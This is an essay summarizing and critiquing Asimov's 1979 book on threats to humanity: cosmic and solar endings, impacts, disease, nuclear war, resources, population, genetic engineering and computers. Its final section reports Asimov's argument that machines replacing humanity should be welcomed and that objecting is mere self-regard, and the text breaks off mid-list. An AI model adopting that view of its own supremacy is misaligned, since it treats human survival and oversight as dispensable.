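# Isaac Asimov's A Choice of Catastrophes (1979) and its catalogue of threats to humanity

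## The book of 1979: its origins, its five classes and its natural catastrophes

*A Choice of Catastrophes* is a popular science book by Isaac Asimov about how human life, or at least civilization, could end. Simon & Schuster published it in October 1979. Asimov sorted the possible disasters into five classes, from the end of the universe to the collapse of technological society. For each one, he explained the science and tried to judge how soon the danger might arrive.

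Asimov (1920–1992) came to the United States from Russia as a small child and taught biochemistry at Boston University until 1958, when he left to write full time. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Asimov, Isaac* (2025), only Robert Heinlein had more influence among American science fiction writers of his era. Asimov also wrote popular science on almost every subject, and had published more than 400 works by the time he died.

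### From essay to book

The book grew out of an essay with the same title. The essay is the last piece in *Life and Time*, a collection Doubleday published in 1978, according to the contents list on Fandom's *Life and Time* page. A fan's review of the collection, *What is life?*, identifies the essay as the one Asimov later expanded. Asimov cites a population figure for 1976 in the essay, so he cannot have finished it much before then.

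In *Vida y tiempo*, the Spanish edition of the collection, Asimov begins with people who wrongly expected the world to end. Among them are the followers of William Miller, a New York farmer, who sold their belongings and waited on hilltops in 1843. He then turns from prophecy to science and works inward from the universe to the Sun, the debris of the solar system, the Earth's crust and climate, other living things, and finally people. The publisher's jacket copy counted twenty catastrophes. Asimov gives most of them a paragraph or two and usually concludes that they are too far off or too unlikely to matter.

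Population growth was the catastrophe Asimov told his readers to fear. The world had four billion people in 1976 and was growing by two percent a year, a rate that doubles the population in thirty-five years. He expected hunger to follow, then a scramble for food that would wreck the land and the sea, and perhaps in the end a desperate government resorting to nuclear weapons. He wrote in closing that all the other catastrophes might never happen and, if they did, would be millions of years away.

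That last remark contradicts the rest of the essay. A few pages earlier, Asimov had warned that the Earth's magnetic field could fall to almost nothing within two thousand years, and that a nuclear war would leave a ruined planet. He had ordered the dangers from widest to narrowest, but that gave him no way to say which deserved attention. In the book, he named and defined the levels, and in the epilogue he added a way to decide which dangers deserved attention. Most of the other added material explains science. Author Wars' *A Choice of Catastrophes* entry lists the first edition at 377 pages, and Asimov spends whole chapters on matters such as the conservation of energy, which the essay barely touches.

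### The five classes

*Las Amenazas de Nuestro Mundo*, the Spanish edition of the book, starts with the origin of the word "catastrophe". It comes from the Greek for turning something upside down, and it once meant the ending of a play, happy or sad. The catastrophe of a comedy was a kiss or a wedding. Because tragedies stay longer in the memory, the word kept only its dark sense. Asimov is concerned with the end of the human species, and he classifies the ways it could happen by how much else would be destroyed.

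| Class | Asimov's definition | Dangers he places there |
|---|---|---|
| First | A change makes the whole universe uninhabitable | Heat death, collapse of the universe, black holes |
| Second | Something happens to the Sun and makes the solar system uninhabitable | Collisions with the Sun, the Sun's own death |
| Third | A convulsion of the Earth makes life on it impossible | Impacts, slowing rotation, volcanoes and earthquakes, ice ages, loss of the magnetic field |
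| Fourth | An event ends human life but leaves other life on Earth | Infectious disease, rival intelligence, war |
| Fifth | An event destroys civilization and leaves survivors in a primitive life for an indefinite time | Exhausted resources, pollution, overpopulation, technology |

Asimov ranks the classes by how much is destroyed. If the Sun fails, the rest of the universe carries on, and if only humanity dies, evolution continues on Earth. He adds that the dangers become nearer and more threatening as they become less cosmic. This is a claim about the universe rather than a consequence of his definitions, since a wider catastrophe need not come later. It roughly holds on his figures, which give the universe perhaps a trillion years and the Sun some billions, while the next ice age is thousands of years away and a war could start at any time. The exceptions are dangers with no predictable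 date. For example, a small black hole heading for the Sun would be a catastrophe of the second class, but it could in principle arrive next year.

Elsewhere the classification is hard to apply, because Asimov defines the classes by outcome but assigns threats to them by cause. Nuclear war is the clearest example. He discusses nuclear bombs under catastrophes of the fourth class, which by definition leave no human survivors. Yet in the essay he had expected a nuclear war to leave a very small number of survivors, which would make it a catastrophe of the fifth class. The 1979 Kirkus Reviews notice of *A Choice of Catastrophes* put war in both classes, calling thermonuclear war a class four catastrophe and also naming war among the routes to class five. Both readings are fair, because a war's class depends on whether anyone survives it.

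The natural dangers have the same problem. Ice ages fall under the third class, in which life on Earth becomes impossible, although human beings have already lived through several of them. Volcanoes and earthquakes are in the same class, although Asimov himself had described their damage as local and temporary. Black holes appear twice, large ones in the part on the universe and miniature ones in the part on the Sun. The classes organize the book well enough, but they can be used to measure how bad an event is only after it has happened.

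### The sorting in the epilogue

In the epilogue, Asimov sorts the whole list again, this time by what a sensible person should worry about. He does this in three steps, each time dividing the remaining catastrophes into two groups and keeping one.

1. He separates what is probable, or even inevitable, from what is extremely improbable, and sets the improbable aside. People will hardly go wrong, he thinks, if they assume that such things will never happen.
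2. From the probable ones he keeps those that threaten in the near future, such as war and famine. Those that lie tens of thousands to billions of years away he sets aside too, because a humanity that fails to solve its near problems will not be around for the distant ones.
3. He asks whether people can avoid what is left. His answer is that they can avoid all of it, provided that they behave rationally.

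Two of his own examples show how it works. Antimatter is matter whose particles carry the opposite charge to those of ordinary matter, and when the two meet, both turn into energy. A lump of it hitting the Earth would do as much harm as a far larger ordinary rock. But as Asimov had explained in the essay, our galaxy seems to consist entirely of ordinary matter, so any sizeable piece of antimatter would have to come from another galaxy. That rules it out at the first step. The Sun's future as a red giant, a hugely swollen late stage in the life of a star, passes the first step because nothing in physics will prevent it, but it is ruled out at the second because it is billions of years away. Neither example reaches the question of whether anybody could do something about it.

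The procedure is quick and mostly sound, but Asimov considers only how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it will come, not how much it would destroy. In the first step, he treats a remote chance of losing one city the same as an equally remote chance of losing everybody. This is odd in a book whose main classification is based only on the amount of destruction. He also gives no threshold for "extremely improbable", which matters for anything that strikes at random.

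### The end of the universe

Asimov's first large natural case rests on two laws of physics. The total amount of energy in the universe never changes, but energy can do work only while there is more of it in one place than in another, and such differences level out by themselves. Asimov illustrates this with two water tanks joined by a pipe, one full and the other nearly empty. When somebody opens the pipe, water rushes across and could turn a turbine on the way, but the flow slows as the levels approach each other. Once they match, all of the water is still there, but it no longer flows and can't turn the turbine.

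Heat behaves in the same way between a hot body and a cold one. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius, who in 1850 extended the rule to all forms of energy, gave the name entropy to the quantity that rises as the distribution evens out. That it always rises is the second law of thermodynamics. When it reaches its maximum, every part of the universe has the same temperature and nothing can change, live or think any more. Physicists call this the heat death. Asimov compares it to a film that stops on a single frame. (His gloss on the first class in the 1981 anthology is therefore a little off: there Asimov, in *Catastrophes*, has "the whole Universe is destroyed", whereas after a heat death the universe lasts for ever and is merely useless.)

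Living things have built order out of disorder for three billion years without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, because the law applies to closed systems and the Earth is not one. Asimov points out that the Sun has to be counted too. Animals live on plants, plants live on sunlight, and the Sun's entropy rises by far more than life on Earth lowers its own.

Asimov takes seriously a loophole in the second law, though, which is that it is a matter of odds, because heat is the random motion of particles. Suppose a bowl holds fifty poker chips numbered 1 to 50. You draw the 49, which stands for a fast particle, put it back, and draw again to find its speed after a collision. Forty-eight of the chips would slow the particle down and only one would speed it up. If ten people who have each drawn a 49 draw again, the chance that all ten particles slow down is (48/50)¹⁰, about two in three,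 while the chance that all ten speed up is (1/50)¹⁰, about one in a hundred quadrillion. Any object large enough to handle contains vastly more than ten particles, which is why nobody has ever seen heat flow by itself from a cold body to a hot one.

Still, very improbable things happen if one waits long enough. Asimov reasons that in an endless heat death, random collisions would occasionally produce a small patch of low entropy and, after an unimaginable time, a patch the size of a universe. Our universe may have started this way. People who survived into the heat death could look for the smaller patches and live off them until a large one appeared. Asimov mentions his own story "The Last Question" (1956) as a bolder version, in which somebody finds a way to reverse entropy on purpose.

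The expansion of the universe greatly weakens this hope. In 1929 the astronomer Edwin Hubble showed that galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distance. If that continues forever, all of them except our own small cluster will eventually be out of reach, leaving about one fifty-billionth of the present universe. That would be too little matter for a new universe to form by chance. Asimov compares this to prospecting for gold in your back yard after having the whole Earth to dig in.

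Asimov also considers the physicist Paul Dirac's 1937 suggestion that gravity might weaken as the universe expands. The Sun would then swell and cool, the Earth would drift away from it, and life would freeze long before any heat death. Asimov doesn't believe this, because the Earth would have to have been hotter in the past, for which he sees no evidence, and because gravity at the beginning would have been too strong for the universe to expand at all.

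Whether the expansion continues for ever depends on how much matter the universe contains. Clusters of galaxies pull on each other, and this gravity slows them as Earth's gravity slows a ball thrown upwards, which falls back unless it leaves faster than escape velocity. Asimov puts the critical density, above which the expansion would eventually reverse, at about 400 hydrogen atoms in the volume of a large living room. Astronomers had found roughly a hundredth of that. Asimov concludes from the evidence of the 1970s that the universe is open, meaning that it will expand without end.

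Asimov then says he believes the opposite, that the universe is closed. Galaxies in many clusters move too fast for their visible mass to hold them together, yet the clusters do not fly apart, so there must be matter that astronomers had missed. In 1977 a group at Harvard reported signs of halos around some clusters with five to ten times the mass of the galaxies inside. In a note he suggests that undiscovered black holes might account for 50 to 90 percent of everything in the universe. But by his own numbers, a universe with ten times the known mass would still have been open, so his belief rests partly on conviction. He writes that astronomers will find the missing mass if they are patient. Later measurements of the universe's expansion were evidence against his view.

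In a closed universe, the galaxies would eventually stop moving apart and fall back together into what the Belgian astronomer Georges Lemaître had called the cosmic egg, which would then explode again. Asimov thinks entropy might even decrease during the contraction, because people have only ever tested the second law in an expanding universe. But as the galaxies approached one another, their light would arrive with more energy and have less and less space to fill, so the whole universe would heat up. Nothing could live anywhere from about a billion years before the egg formed until about a billion years after it exploded.

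Asimov estimates, in what he calls a mere guess, that the expansion will halt in half a trillion years and that the universe will collapse into the cosmic egg half a trillion years after that. In the essay he had put the start of the contraction only about twenty-five billion years away, which shows how uncertain these figures are. Since he also puts the heat death a trillion years away, humanity has about the same time left in either case. He suspects that the universe will collapse, though the heat death would be gentler and easier to escape.

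### The Sun as a red giant

There is no such doubt about the Sun. Asimov argues in a note that the conservation of energy is enough to show this, even without knowing what makes the Sun shine. Whatever the fuel is, the supply is finite, so the Sun must have had a beginning and must have an end, and only the details are open to argument.

The Sun has about 330,000 times the mass of the Earth, and the weight of its outer layers crushes the atoms at its centre, leaving bare hydrogen nuclei. At about fifteen million degrees, these nuclei collide and sometimes fuse into helium, which releases the heat that makes the Sun shine and keeps it from shrinking further. The Sun has burned hydrogen this way for about five billion years. When the fuel runs short, its interior will change, it will swell into a red giant, and the Earth will become too hot for any life.

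In the essay, Asimov had put this about eight billion years away; Kirkus Reviews reports a figure of seven billion for the book. He expected humanity, or whatever had descended from it, to have moved to younger stars by then. He was less sure that people would bother to stay on Earth, though he mentioned that some engineering could keep it habitable for a few tens of thousands of years longer despite the heat.

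A smaller change would be enough to kill us. If the Sun became slightly hotter or colder, the oceans might boil or freeze, though the Sun itself would hardly be different. Asimov answers in the essay that geology and fossils both indicate the Sun has been steady for billions of years, and he saw no reason why it should not stay so for several billion more. This argument is decent against a large change but weaker against a brief flicker, which might leave little trace in the rocks.

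### Comets and asteroids

An impact is a different sort of danger because its odds can be estimated but its date can't. The planets keep to their orbits, and Asimov dismissed Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist whose popular books claimed that Venus had nearly collided with the Earth in ancient times. But the space between the planets contains rubble. Most of what hits the Earth is dust that burns up in the air, but some asteroids have orbits that bring them within a few million kilometres of us, and there must be smaller ones that come closer. Comets are less predictable because, Asimov notes, they have so little mass that the pull of a planet they pass can change their paths drastically.

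Asimov explains the odds most clearly in the essay. The craters on the Moon, Mars and Mercury show how heavy the bombardment once was. Each impact removed one object from circulation, so much less is left to fall, but there is now far more on the ground to hit. Asimov's example is the meteorite that made the large crater in Arizona. One that size would wipe out a city today, and if it fell into the ocean, the waves would devastate coasts around the world. He thought that really catastrophic collisions came tens of thousands of years apart. One could happen tomorrow, but probably none would for a long time, and by then people might have set up a watch in space like the iceberg patrol in the North Atlantic.

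It is hard to say how the epilogue's procedure should treat such an impact. If these impacts come every 20,000 years on average, the chance of one in any given century, including this one, is about one in two hundred. That is neither extremely improbable nor safely distant, so an impact fits neither the first step nor the second. It would easily fit the third, since Asimov had already named the remedy. The impacts he describes would also fall well short of his third class, which requires that life on Earth become impossible, because they would destroy a city or at most a coastline. Impacts that could come closer to meeting that definition are covered in research that appeared after the book.

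### The lesser natural dangers

Most of the remaining natural threats either act slowly or depend on too many assumptions. The tides are gradually lengthening the day, which would eventually make the difference between day and night unbearable, but not for many millions of years. The continents drift slowly enough that people can easily live with it. Some writers had speculated that planetary alignments disturb the Sun, which then sets off earthquakes. Asimov counted the assumptions and concluded that even if all of them held, the damage would be local.

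The glaciers have advanced four times in the last million years. A fifth advance would threaten billions of people who depend on farms, mines and cities that they cannot move, but Asimov expected humans to control the climate before then. Astronomers suspected that star-sized black holes existed, but these were so distant that a collision was billions of years off. A miniature black hole, if such things exist, could arrive unseen. Losing the Earth's magnetic field would let in more cosmic rays, which are fast particles from exploding stars that cause mutations. Asimov thought this dangerous mainly if a star exploded nearby at the same time, a coincidence that he suggested may have killed the dinosaurs.

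## What the book said about disease, war, resources and technology

The book's later chapters deal with dangers that could strike within a lifetime. Asimov begins with other living things. People beat the big predators long ago, and he calls the fight with rats and insects a draw. DDT and similar poisons kill most of an insect population, but the few resistant survivors breed and soon restore its numbers. He doesn't think pests could wipe out humanity unless something else had badly weakened us first. Germs, which are smaller and breed faster, have come closer to doing so than any animal.

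### Disease

In *Isaac Asimov on the History of Infectious Disease*, an excerpt from the book that a magazine reprinted in June 2020, Asimov ranks the Black Death of the fourteenth century as the worst epidemic in history. He estimates that it killed 25 million people in Europe and perhaps a third of humanity, 60 million or more in all. These figures are inconsistent. If 60 million was a third of humanity, only 180 million people were alive at the time, but he elsewhere puts the world's population at 500 million by the time of Columbus. Either the share is too high or the toll is too low. He estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 30 million people in one year, less than 2 percent of the world's population. Later estimates are often nearer 50 million, which is still under 3 percent.

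Asimov concludes that epidemics can no longer cause a catastrophe, or even a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic, as long as civilization and its medicine survive. For most of history, people had no defence because they did not know that disease spreads by infection. After Louis Pasteur put forward his germ theory in the 1860s, doctors could look for the microbe behind a disease, weaken it and use it as a vaccine, and they had a reason to wash their hands. Clean water, the control of mosquitoes and fleas, and finally antibiotics reduced the danger further.

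Asimov expects new strains of disease because microbes multiply so quickly that some mutation will now and then make a disease deadlier, or change it so much that the body's antibodies no longer work. He says laboratories can make a vaccine once the strain has appeared, and cites the American campaign of 1976 against swine flu, which he says turned out to be unnecessary but "showed what could be done". He doesn't mention that officials stopped the campaign after some vaccinated people developed a paralysing nerve disorder. He discusses antibiotic-resistant bacteria only briefly, saying that doctors can use bigger doses or newer drugs.

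American doctors reported the first cases of AIDS in 1981, less than two years after the book came out. The United Nations estimates that the disease has killed more than 40 million people, which is more than Asimov's figure for 1918, though over four decades instead of one year. For COVID-19, the World Health Organization estimates about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2 percent of the world's population. Neither disease killed nearly as large a share of humanity as the 1918 influenza, so Asimov's forecast was right by that measure.

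Some of his reasons have held up better than others. Vaccines against COVID-19 were ready about a year after the virus appeared, much as he would have expected. But he assumed that a new disease causes symptoms early, whereas people can carry HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, for years without feeling ill. HIV also mutates so fast that forty years of work have not produced a vaccine, and patients have to take drugs for life to survive.

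He also considers germs from space, which the chemist Svante Arrhenius had proposed in 1908 as the origin of life on Earth. The astronomer Fred Hoyle thought that comets might carry them, and Earth had passed through the tail of Halley's comet in 1910, eight years before the influenza pandemic of 1918. Asimov thinks it very unlikely that such germs could cause disease in people, because a microbe has to be closely adapted to its host. People don't catch Dutch elm disease for this reason, and a microbe that formed in a comet would have had no chance to adapt to humans.

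### War

Asimov argued that microbes had failed to wipe out humanity and that only a species as intelligent as ours could do so. Of the candidates he considered, he thought only humans themselves posed such a threat. Dolphins have slightly larger brains than humans, but they can't threaten anybody without hands or fire. Asimov had argued in another book that our galaxy might hold 390 million technological civilizations, the nearest perhaps forty light-years away. None seems to have disturbed the Earth in 4.6 billion years, most likely because the journey would take centuries.

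Asimov traces war to intelligence rather than to special wickedness. When two animals fight, the loser runs away and the winner is satisfied. A creature with memory and foresight sees that a beaten rival may come back, so it has a reason to kill the rival, and the rival has a reason to plan revenge.

For most of history, war was cruel but did not endanger civilization, because conquerors wanted tribute and had to leave the conquered able to pay it. Nomadic raiders were more destructive because they took what they could carry and wrecked the rest. Even so, Asimov thinks Western readers overrate the fall of Rome. In about 850, when western Europe was at a low point, it made up perhaps 7 percent of the civilized world, and Byzantium, Baghdad, India and China were doing well. The Mongols did far more damage in the thirteenth century. One of their armies ruined the irrigation canals of the Tigris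 and Euphrates, which every earlier conqueror had spared. But they too ended up governing cities instead of levelling them. Gunpowder then ended the nomad threat, because making it took a chemical industry that no nomads had.

It also made wars between civilized states steadily worse, until the old restraint stopped working. Asimov gives two reasons. Weapons can now destroy everything the two sides are fighting over, and perhaps humanity too. Armies have also become so large and complicated that ordinary generals can no longer manage them, which might lead to a disaster nobody intended.

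Asimov thinks a long, all-out nuclear war would kill everybody or leave a few people in such misery that they would probably die out, so he puts it in the fourth class. A smaller war, he adds, could still end civilization. Insects, plants and microbes might survive and repopulate the Earth. He does not estimate the number of dead or explain how the war would reach people far from any target.

Asimov thinks that sane leaders will avoid nuclear war, and he cites some evidence. Both superpowers gave way a little in the Cuban crisis of 1962. The United States accepted a humiliating defeat in Vietnam without using a nuclear weapon, and neither superpower let its allies' wars in the Middle East continue until it had to intervene. He also thinks that a smaller nuclear power that threatened to use a bomb would immediately face opposition from both superpowers.

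Not all leaders are sane, and Asimov can easily imagine a Hitler who had lost everything ordering a nuclear attack, though he can also imagine the generals disobeying. A subordinate might panic, or a chain of small steps might lead to a war that nobody wanted, as in 1914. Asimov says the only sure protection is to destroy all the weapons.

The record Asimov relies on was also short, since in 1979 both superpowers had had the bomb for only thirty years. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2 percent a year, the odds of avoiding one for thirty years would still have been slightly better than even (0.98³⁰ is about 0.55), but the odds of avoiding one for a century would be about one in eight. Three decades without nuclear war are therefore some evidence of restraint, but they can't show that the risk is low enough to live with for long.

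### Resources, energy and climate

For the fifth class, Asimov supposes that war is over and a federal world government deals with the large problems, though he admits this sounds like a fairy tale. He then asks whether even a peaceful world could run out of the materials its technology needs.

Metals have run out locally before. By about 2500 BC the Middle East had used up its own tin, which smiths needed for bronze. Traders went further and further to find more, and eventually iron made the shortage unimportant. Asimov expects people to respond to future shortages in the same two ways, by finding new sources and by using substitutes. According to some estimates from the 1970s, copper, tin, zinc, silver and several other metals would run out within twenty-five years, though none of them did. Asimov replies that glass fibres carrying light could replace copper cables, and that the floor of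 the Pacific holds about 11,000 tonnes of metallic lumps per square kilometre. People also scatter metals rather than destroy them, so metals can be recovered from rubbish dumps.

Pollution has the same remedy, since it consists of things people throw away faster than nature can reuse them. All this recycling takes energy, so he thinks the whole question of resources comes down to energy. He calls a shortage of it the most imminent catastrophe in the book, partly because countries might fight a nuclear war over what was left. By his figures, the world had 660 billion barrels of oil, enough for thirty-three years, and output would probably be far below demand by 1990. He mentions that experts had already predicted a peak in the 1940s and then in the 1960s, but he didn't believe the date could keep moving. It did keep moving, and the world now uses about 100 million barrels a day, compared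 with 60 million then.

Coal and oil shale could have filled the gap for centuries, but burning them releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat. Asimov says the gas had risen from 0.029 percent of the air in 1900 to 0.032 percent, and he expected 0.038 percent by 2000, with the world about 1 °C warmer than in 1900. The actual figures were about 0.037 percent and 0.7 °C of warming. In a footnote, he judges that this warming will probably outweigh the cooling from dust in the air.

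Asimov thought it would take much more warming to melt the ice caps. He feared a runaway effect, in which a warmer ocean gives off more carbon dioxide, which warms it further, until the water boils, and he worried that this might come too soon for technology to prevent it. Climate scientists now consider it practically impossible for fossil fuels alone to boil the oceans, but serious harm begins at far lower temperatures.

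Physicians for Civil Defense (2015), an American group hostile to climate policy, read these pages very differently in a newsletter article named after the book. The group discusses Asimov alongside the 1970s press, which it says was full of warnings of global cooling that all major scientific organizations endorsed. Asimov's chapter is evidence against such a sweeping claim, since he was a popular writer who followed the science of the day and he treated warming as the nearer danger. The article also reports him as saying that people could burn fossil fuels for a long time without serious effect until nuclear power replaced them, but Asimov said this depended on wind, tides, fuel crops and other renewable sources keeping the burning below a dangerous level.

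Asimov worried that fission leaves waste that stays deadly for thousands of years, and that terrorists might steal plutonium. For the long term, he preferred fusion, the process that powers the Sun, and solar panels in orbit that would beam energy down as microwaves. He thought both could be working by 2020, given peace and goodwill, but neither was working by then.

### Population and an ageing world

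If all of this succeeded, the population would grow, as it always has after a success. Asimov puts population growth at under 0.02 percent a year before farming, 0.5 percent in 1800 and 2 percent in the 1970s. Between 1800 and the 1970s, the population grew fourfold, from one billion to four billion, but the number of people added each year grew sixteenfold, from 5 million to 80 million.

He then shows that no technology could keep up with population growth. If the population doubles every thirty-five years, the four billion people of 1979 become 4 billion × 2^(*t*/35) after *t* years. The table shows when the population would reach each of his limits. For the last two, he assumes that the average person weighs 45 kilograms.

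| Limit | Multiple of the 1979 population | Years needed | Asimov's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion, the highest estimate he cites of what a well-run Earth could feed | 12.5 | about 130 | about 120 |
| 1.2 trillion, if people killed all other animals and lived on plants | 300 | about 290 | 300 |
| Human bodies weigh as much as the Earth | 33 trillion | about 1,570 | 1,800 |
| Human bodies weigh as much as the universe | 1.7 × 10⁴¹ | about 4,800 | just over 5,000 |

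By his own assumptions, the last two dates should be slightly earlier, which strengthens the point. Being able to feed three hundred times as many people, rather than twelve times as many, would delay the limit by less than two centuries. Growth has to stop, either because more people die or because fewer are born. If births don't fall, famine, disease and war will raise the death rate. Methods of contraception already existed, and the obstacles to using them were habit and the belief that large families are a blessing.

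Asimov did not expect growth to continue at the 2 percent used in the calculation. He noticed that the rate had already slipped to 1.8 percent during the 1970s, and he hoped the population might peak at no more than eight billion and then fall. Actual growth has been between the two. Constant growth would have brought the population to eight billion in 2014, but it reached that number in 2022. Growth is now below 1 percent a year, and the United Nations, in its 2024 projections, expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Asimov was right that birth rates could fall without compulsion in most places, but the peak will be higher and later than he hoped. He was wrong about food production, which he thought was close to its limit and might soon decline. It kept growing faster than the population.

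Fewer births also mean an older population. In the United States, people over sixty-five made up 4 percent of the population in 1900 and nearly 10 percent in 1970. Asimov wonders whether a world of old people would lose its daring and slowly decline. He argues that old people seem set in their ways largely because society treats education as something for children, which adults are glad to have escaped. He imagines a Global Computerized Library that people of any age could use from a screen at home to learn about bread, Roman coins or the kings of England at their own speed. This is a very good description of the internet for 1979, but Asimov was too hopeful in thinking that people would use it mostly to study.

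### Genetic technology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA at chosen places with enzymes and joining the pieces to DNA from another species. Asimov's example of its use is insulin, the hormone that diabetics lack. Insulin then came from slaughtered animals, which limited the supply because each animal has only one pancreas, and it differed slightly from human insulin. Bacteria with the human gene could make human insulin in any quantity, and were doing so commercially by 1982.

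The same technique might accidentally produce a germ new to the human body, possibly worse than the Black Death. In 1974 a group of the scientists involved took special precautions against this, and for a while there was pressure to stop the research. Asimov thinks stopping it would have been a tragedy, because the benefits were so large and the chance of disaster so small. He suggests doing the riskiest experiments in orbiting laboratories, surrounded by thousands of kilometres of vacuum. He doesn't discuss here the possibility that someone might make such a germ on purpose.

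Asimov is calmer still about changing people, and says that many of the fears come from simplistic thinking, mostly because people follow one cause and forget everything else that would be going on. A clone of Einstein, for example, would have grown in a different womb and lived in a different society, so he might have no great interest in physics. Cloning would be more useful for growing a new heart or liver that the patient's body would accept, or for saving endangered animals.

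Asimov applies the same reasoning to artificial wombs. Some people feared that women would lose the ability to bear children and that humanity would then die out if the machines failed. He replies that evolution is too slow to cause this even over a hundred generations, and that many women would still prefer pregnancy. He adds that doctors could watch an embryo in the laboratory and correct small faults.

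If parents could choose the sex of their children, Asimov expects too many boys at first. The shortage of girls would then lead the next generation of parents to want daughters, and the numbers would even out. Something like this happened after ultrasound scans let parents find out the sex of a fetus and abort girls. Asimov was right about the direction, but he says too little about the people who would live through the imbalance. In South Korea, the ratio took about two decades to return to normal. In China, it stayed badly skewed for longer, and millions of men grew up with little chance of marrying.

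Asimov's weakest answer concerns rulers who might breed a master race or a class of docile workers. He asks why Asian laboratories would want to produce tall blond Nordics, and what docile workers would do in a world without wars, where computers handle the drudgery. But a government could pursue its own idea of a perfect citizen, and a worried reader would not assume a world without wars.

In the long run, Asimov expects people to guide their own evolution and space colonies to diverge into dozens or hundreds of species. He welcomes this, and sees no loss if *Homo sapiens* disappears because its descendants have become other species, as long as they are at least as intelligent.

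### Choosing to have no catastrophes

Asimov ends the epilogue by writing that "we can deliberately choose to have no catastrophes at all," a passage quoted in a reader's review on LibraryThing. He says this requires people to act rationally and humanely and to give up national security and local pride, which he regards as leftovers from the nineteenth century. He sees the real enemies as poverty, ignorance and indifference to the laws of nature. If people manage this for a century, he argues, they can spread into space and will no longer depend on one planet or star.

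Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review but found its optimism strained, with "too much belief in sweet reason" and too little evidence of how it might prevail. This is a fair criticism of the epilogue, where Asimov only lists what people would have to do. The earlier chapters contain more of an answer. The superpowers had avoided nuclear war, and birth rates had started to fall, which he attributes partly to social pressure. He could also have cited two smaller examples from the book. The geneticists had restrained themselves in 1974, before anyone was hurt, and manufacturers were already using less of the spray-can gases that seemed to damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase out those gases in 1987.

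However, none of these cases required anybody to give up national rivalry. The superpowers held back because each feared for itself, and couples had fewer children for their own reasons. This is good evidence that people can avoid particular disasters while remaining as suspicious and patriotic as before. Asimov asks people to give up that suspicion and patriotism, and these cases are hardly evidence that they will.

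The LibraryThing reviewer thought Asimov was too optimistic about how far people could expand into the universe, and the absence of the power stations he predicted for 2020 supports that view. Space colonies would protect humanity from an asteroid or a dying Sun, but not necessarily from war, since colonists could also fight. Asimov also places the colonies after the dangerous century, when he expects a sensible humanity to have solved its problems on Earth and be able to build them.

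## What the book said about computers replacing people

Asimov turns to computers in the last few pages before the epilogue. After saying that it would not matter if *Homo sapiens* gave way to its own descendants, he asks whether something else might catch up with humanity and replace it. He thinks no animal will do so for millions of years unless people engineer one to be intelligent, and that they would probably accept such an animal only as an ally. But he says people have already made another kind of intelligence, the computer, which is not made of living matter.

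Asimov briefly recounts the history of the computer. The English mathematician Charles Babbage began building one in 1822 but failed because he had only mechanical parts. ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built during the Second World War, had 19,000 vacuum tubes, weighed 30 tonnes and used as much power as a locomotive. By the late 1970s, a $300 machine was twenty times faster than ENIAC, thousands of times more reliable and used no more power than a light bulb. Asimov expected computers to enter homes in the 1980s as television had in the 1950s.

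Asimov says that computers had so far only carried out simple operations set by a programmer, though with extraordinary speed and patience. He sees a rudimentary intelligence beginning in machines that correct themselves and modify their own programs. He gives no example, but in the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a draughts program that adjusted how it judged positions until it played better than he did. It could do nothing else, so calling it intelligent would be generous. Still, Asimov was right to single out self-modification, because today's AI systems get most of their abilities by adjusting billions of internal numbers during training, and very few from rules that somebody wrote down.

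### Losing skills to machines

Asimov starts with the fear that human minds will decay. If computers take over the world's routine mental work, and later some work that is not routine, people may get out of practice. Eventually they might not be intelligent enough to use the machines properly, and civilization would collapse.

Asimov replies that people must have had the same fear many times before. Experienced builders surely despised the first measuring rod, because it let any fool read off a length they had learned to judge by eye. Writing must have horrified the old bards, because it allowed a boy of ten to recite the *Iliad* without having heard it. Steam and electricity took over heavy work, yet athletes are as strong as ever and office workers keep fit by running or playing tennis. He admits that some skills disappeared, since hardly anybody can recite a long epic today, but he thinks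 the exchange was worth it. Nobody could have built the Taj Mahal by eye, and few people would know Tolstoy's novels if they had to find someone who had memorized them.

The example of muscles is weaker than Asimov makes it sound. Athletes show that people can stay strong without physical labour, but not that most people do. The World Health Organization estimates that nearly a third of adults got too little exercise in 2022. If thinking goes the same way, some people will exercise their minds for pleasure, but a great many will not.

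The measuring rod is a better example, but it works because a builder who has a rod no longer needs a good eye. People still need other skills after a machine can do the work. A student may need such a skill to learn the next thing, and a professional may need it when the machine is missing or wrong. Two studies from 2025 tested such cases.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised marks on the practice problems by 48 percent, but students who had used it scored 17 percent lower on a later exam without help than those who had never had it. The version that gave hints raised practice marks even more and did little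 or no harm in the exam. So the damage came from students letting the machine do the exercise for them, which they could have avoided.

The other study concerns people who already had the skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4 percent in examinations done without AI. This was not a randomized trial, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. But the doctors were experienced, and the second period began only a few months after the first, which would be a short time to lose part of a skill that takes years to acquire.

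Asimov's reply therefore works for filing and long sums, the jobs he had in mind, but not for judgement that people still need. He had imagined a worse case himself twenty years earlier in *The Feeling of Power*, a story set in a future where everyone has forgotten how to do arithmetic. A lowly technician works out how to multiply on paper, and the generals are delighted because a man who can calculate is cheaper to put inside a missile than a computer. The story is a joke, but it depends on a society that gave up a skill without noticing and could not easily get it back.

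### The successor argument

Asimov acknowledges that his reply assumes computers will do only routine work. But he considers whether they could also build Taj Mahals, write symphonies and arrive at great new scientific generalizations. If they learned every human mental skill and served as the brains of robots with stronger and more durable bodies than ours, humanity might become obsolete. He calls this a catastrophe of the fourth class, the kind that ends human life, and adds that in this case people would leave behind heirs they had created.

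He then asks what he calls a cynical question: why not? His case has three parts.

1. Evolution has always altered species or replaced them with others that suited their surroundings better, and there is no reason why it should stop with us. Perhaps all those ages of trial and error were only the slow way to reach a species clever enough to direct the process and design something better.
2. In that case, people ought to applaud their replacement as they applaud the replacement of reptiles by mammals. They could object only out of self-regard, which he calls a frivolous reason.
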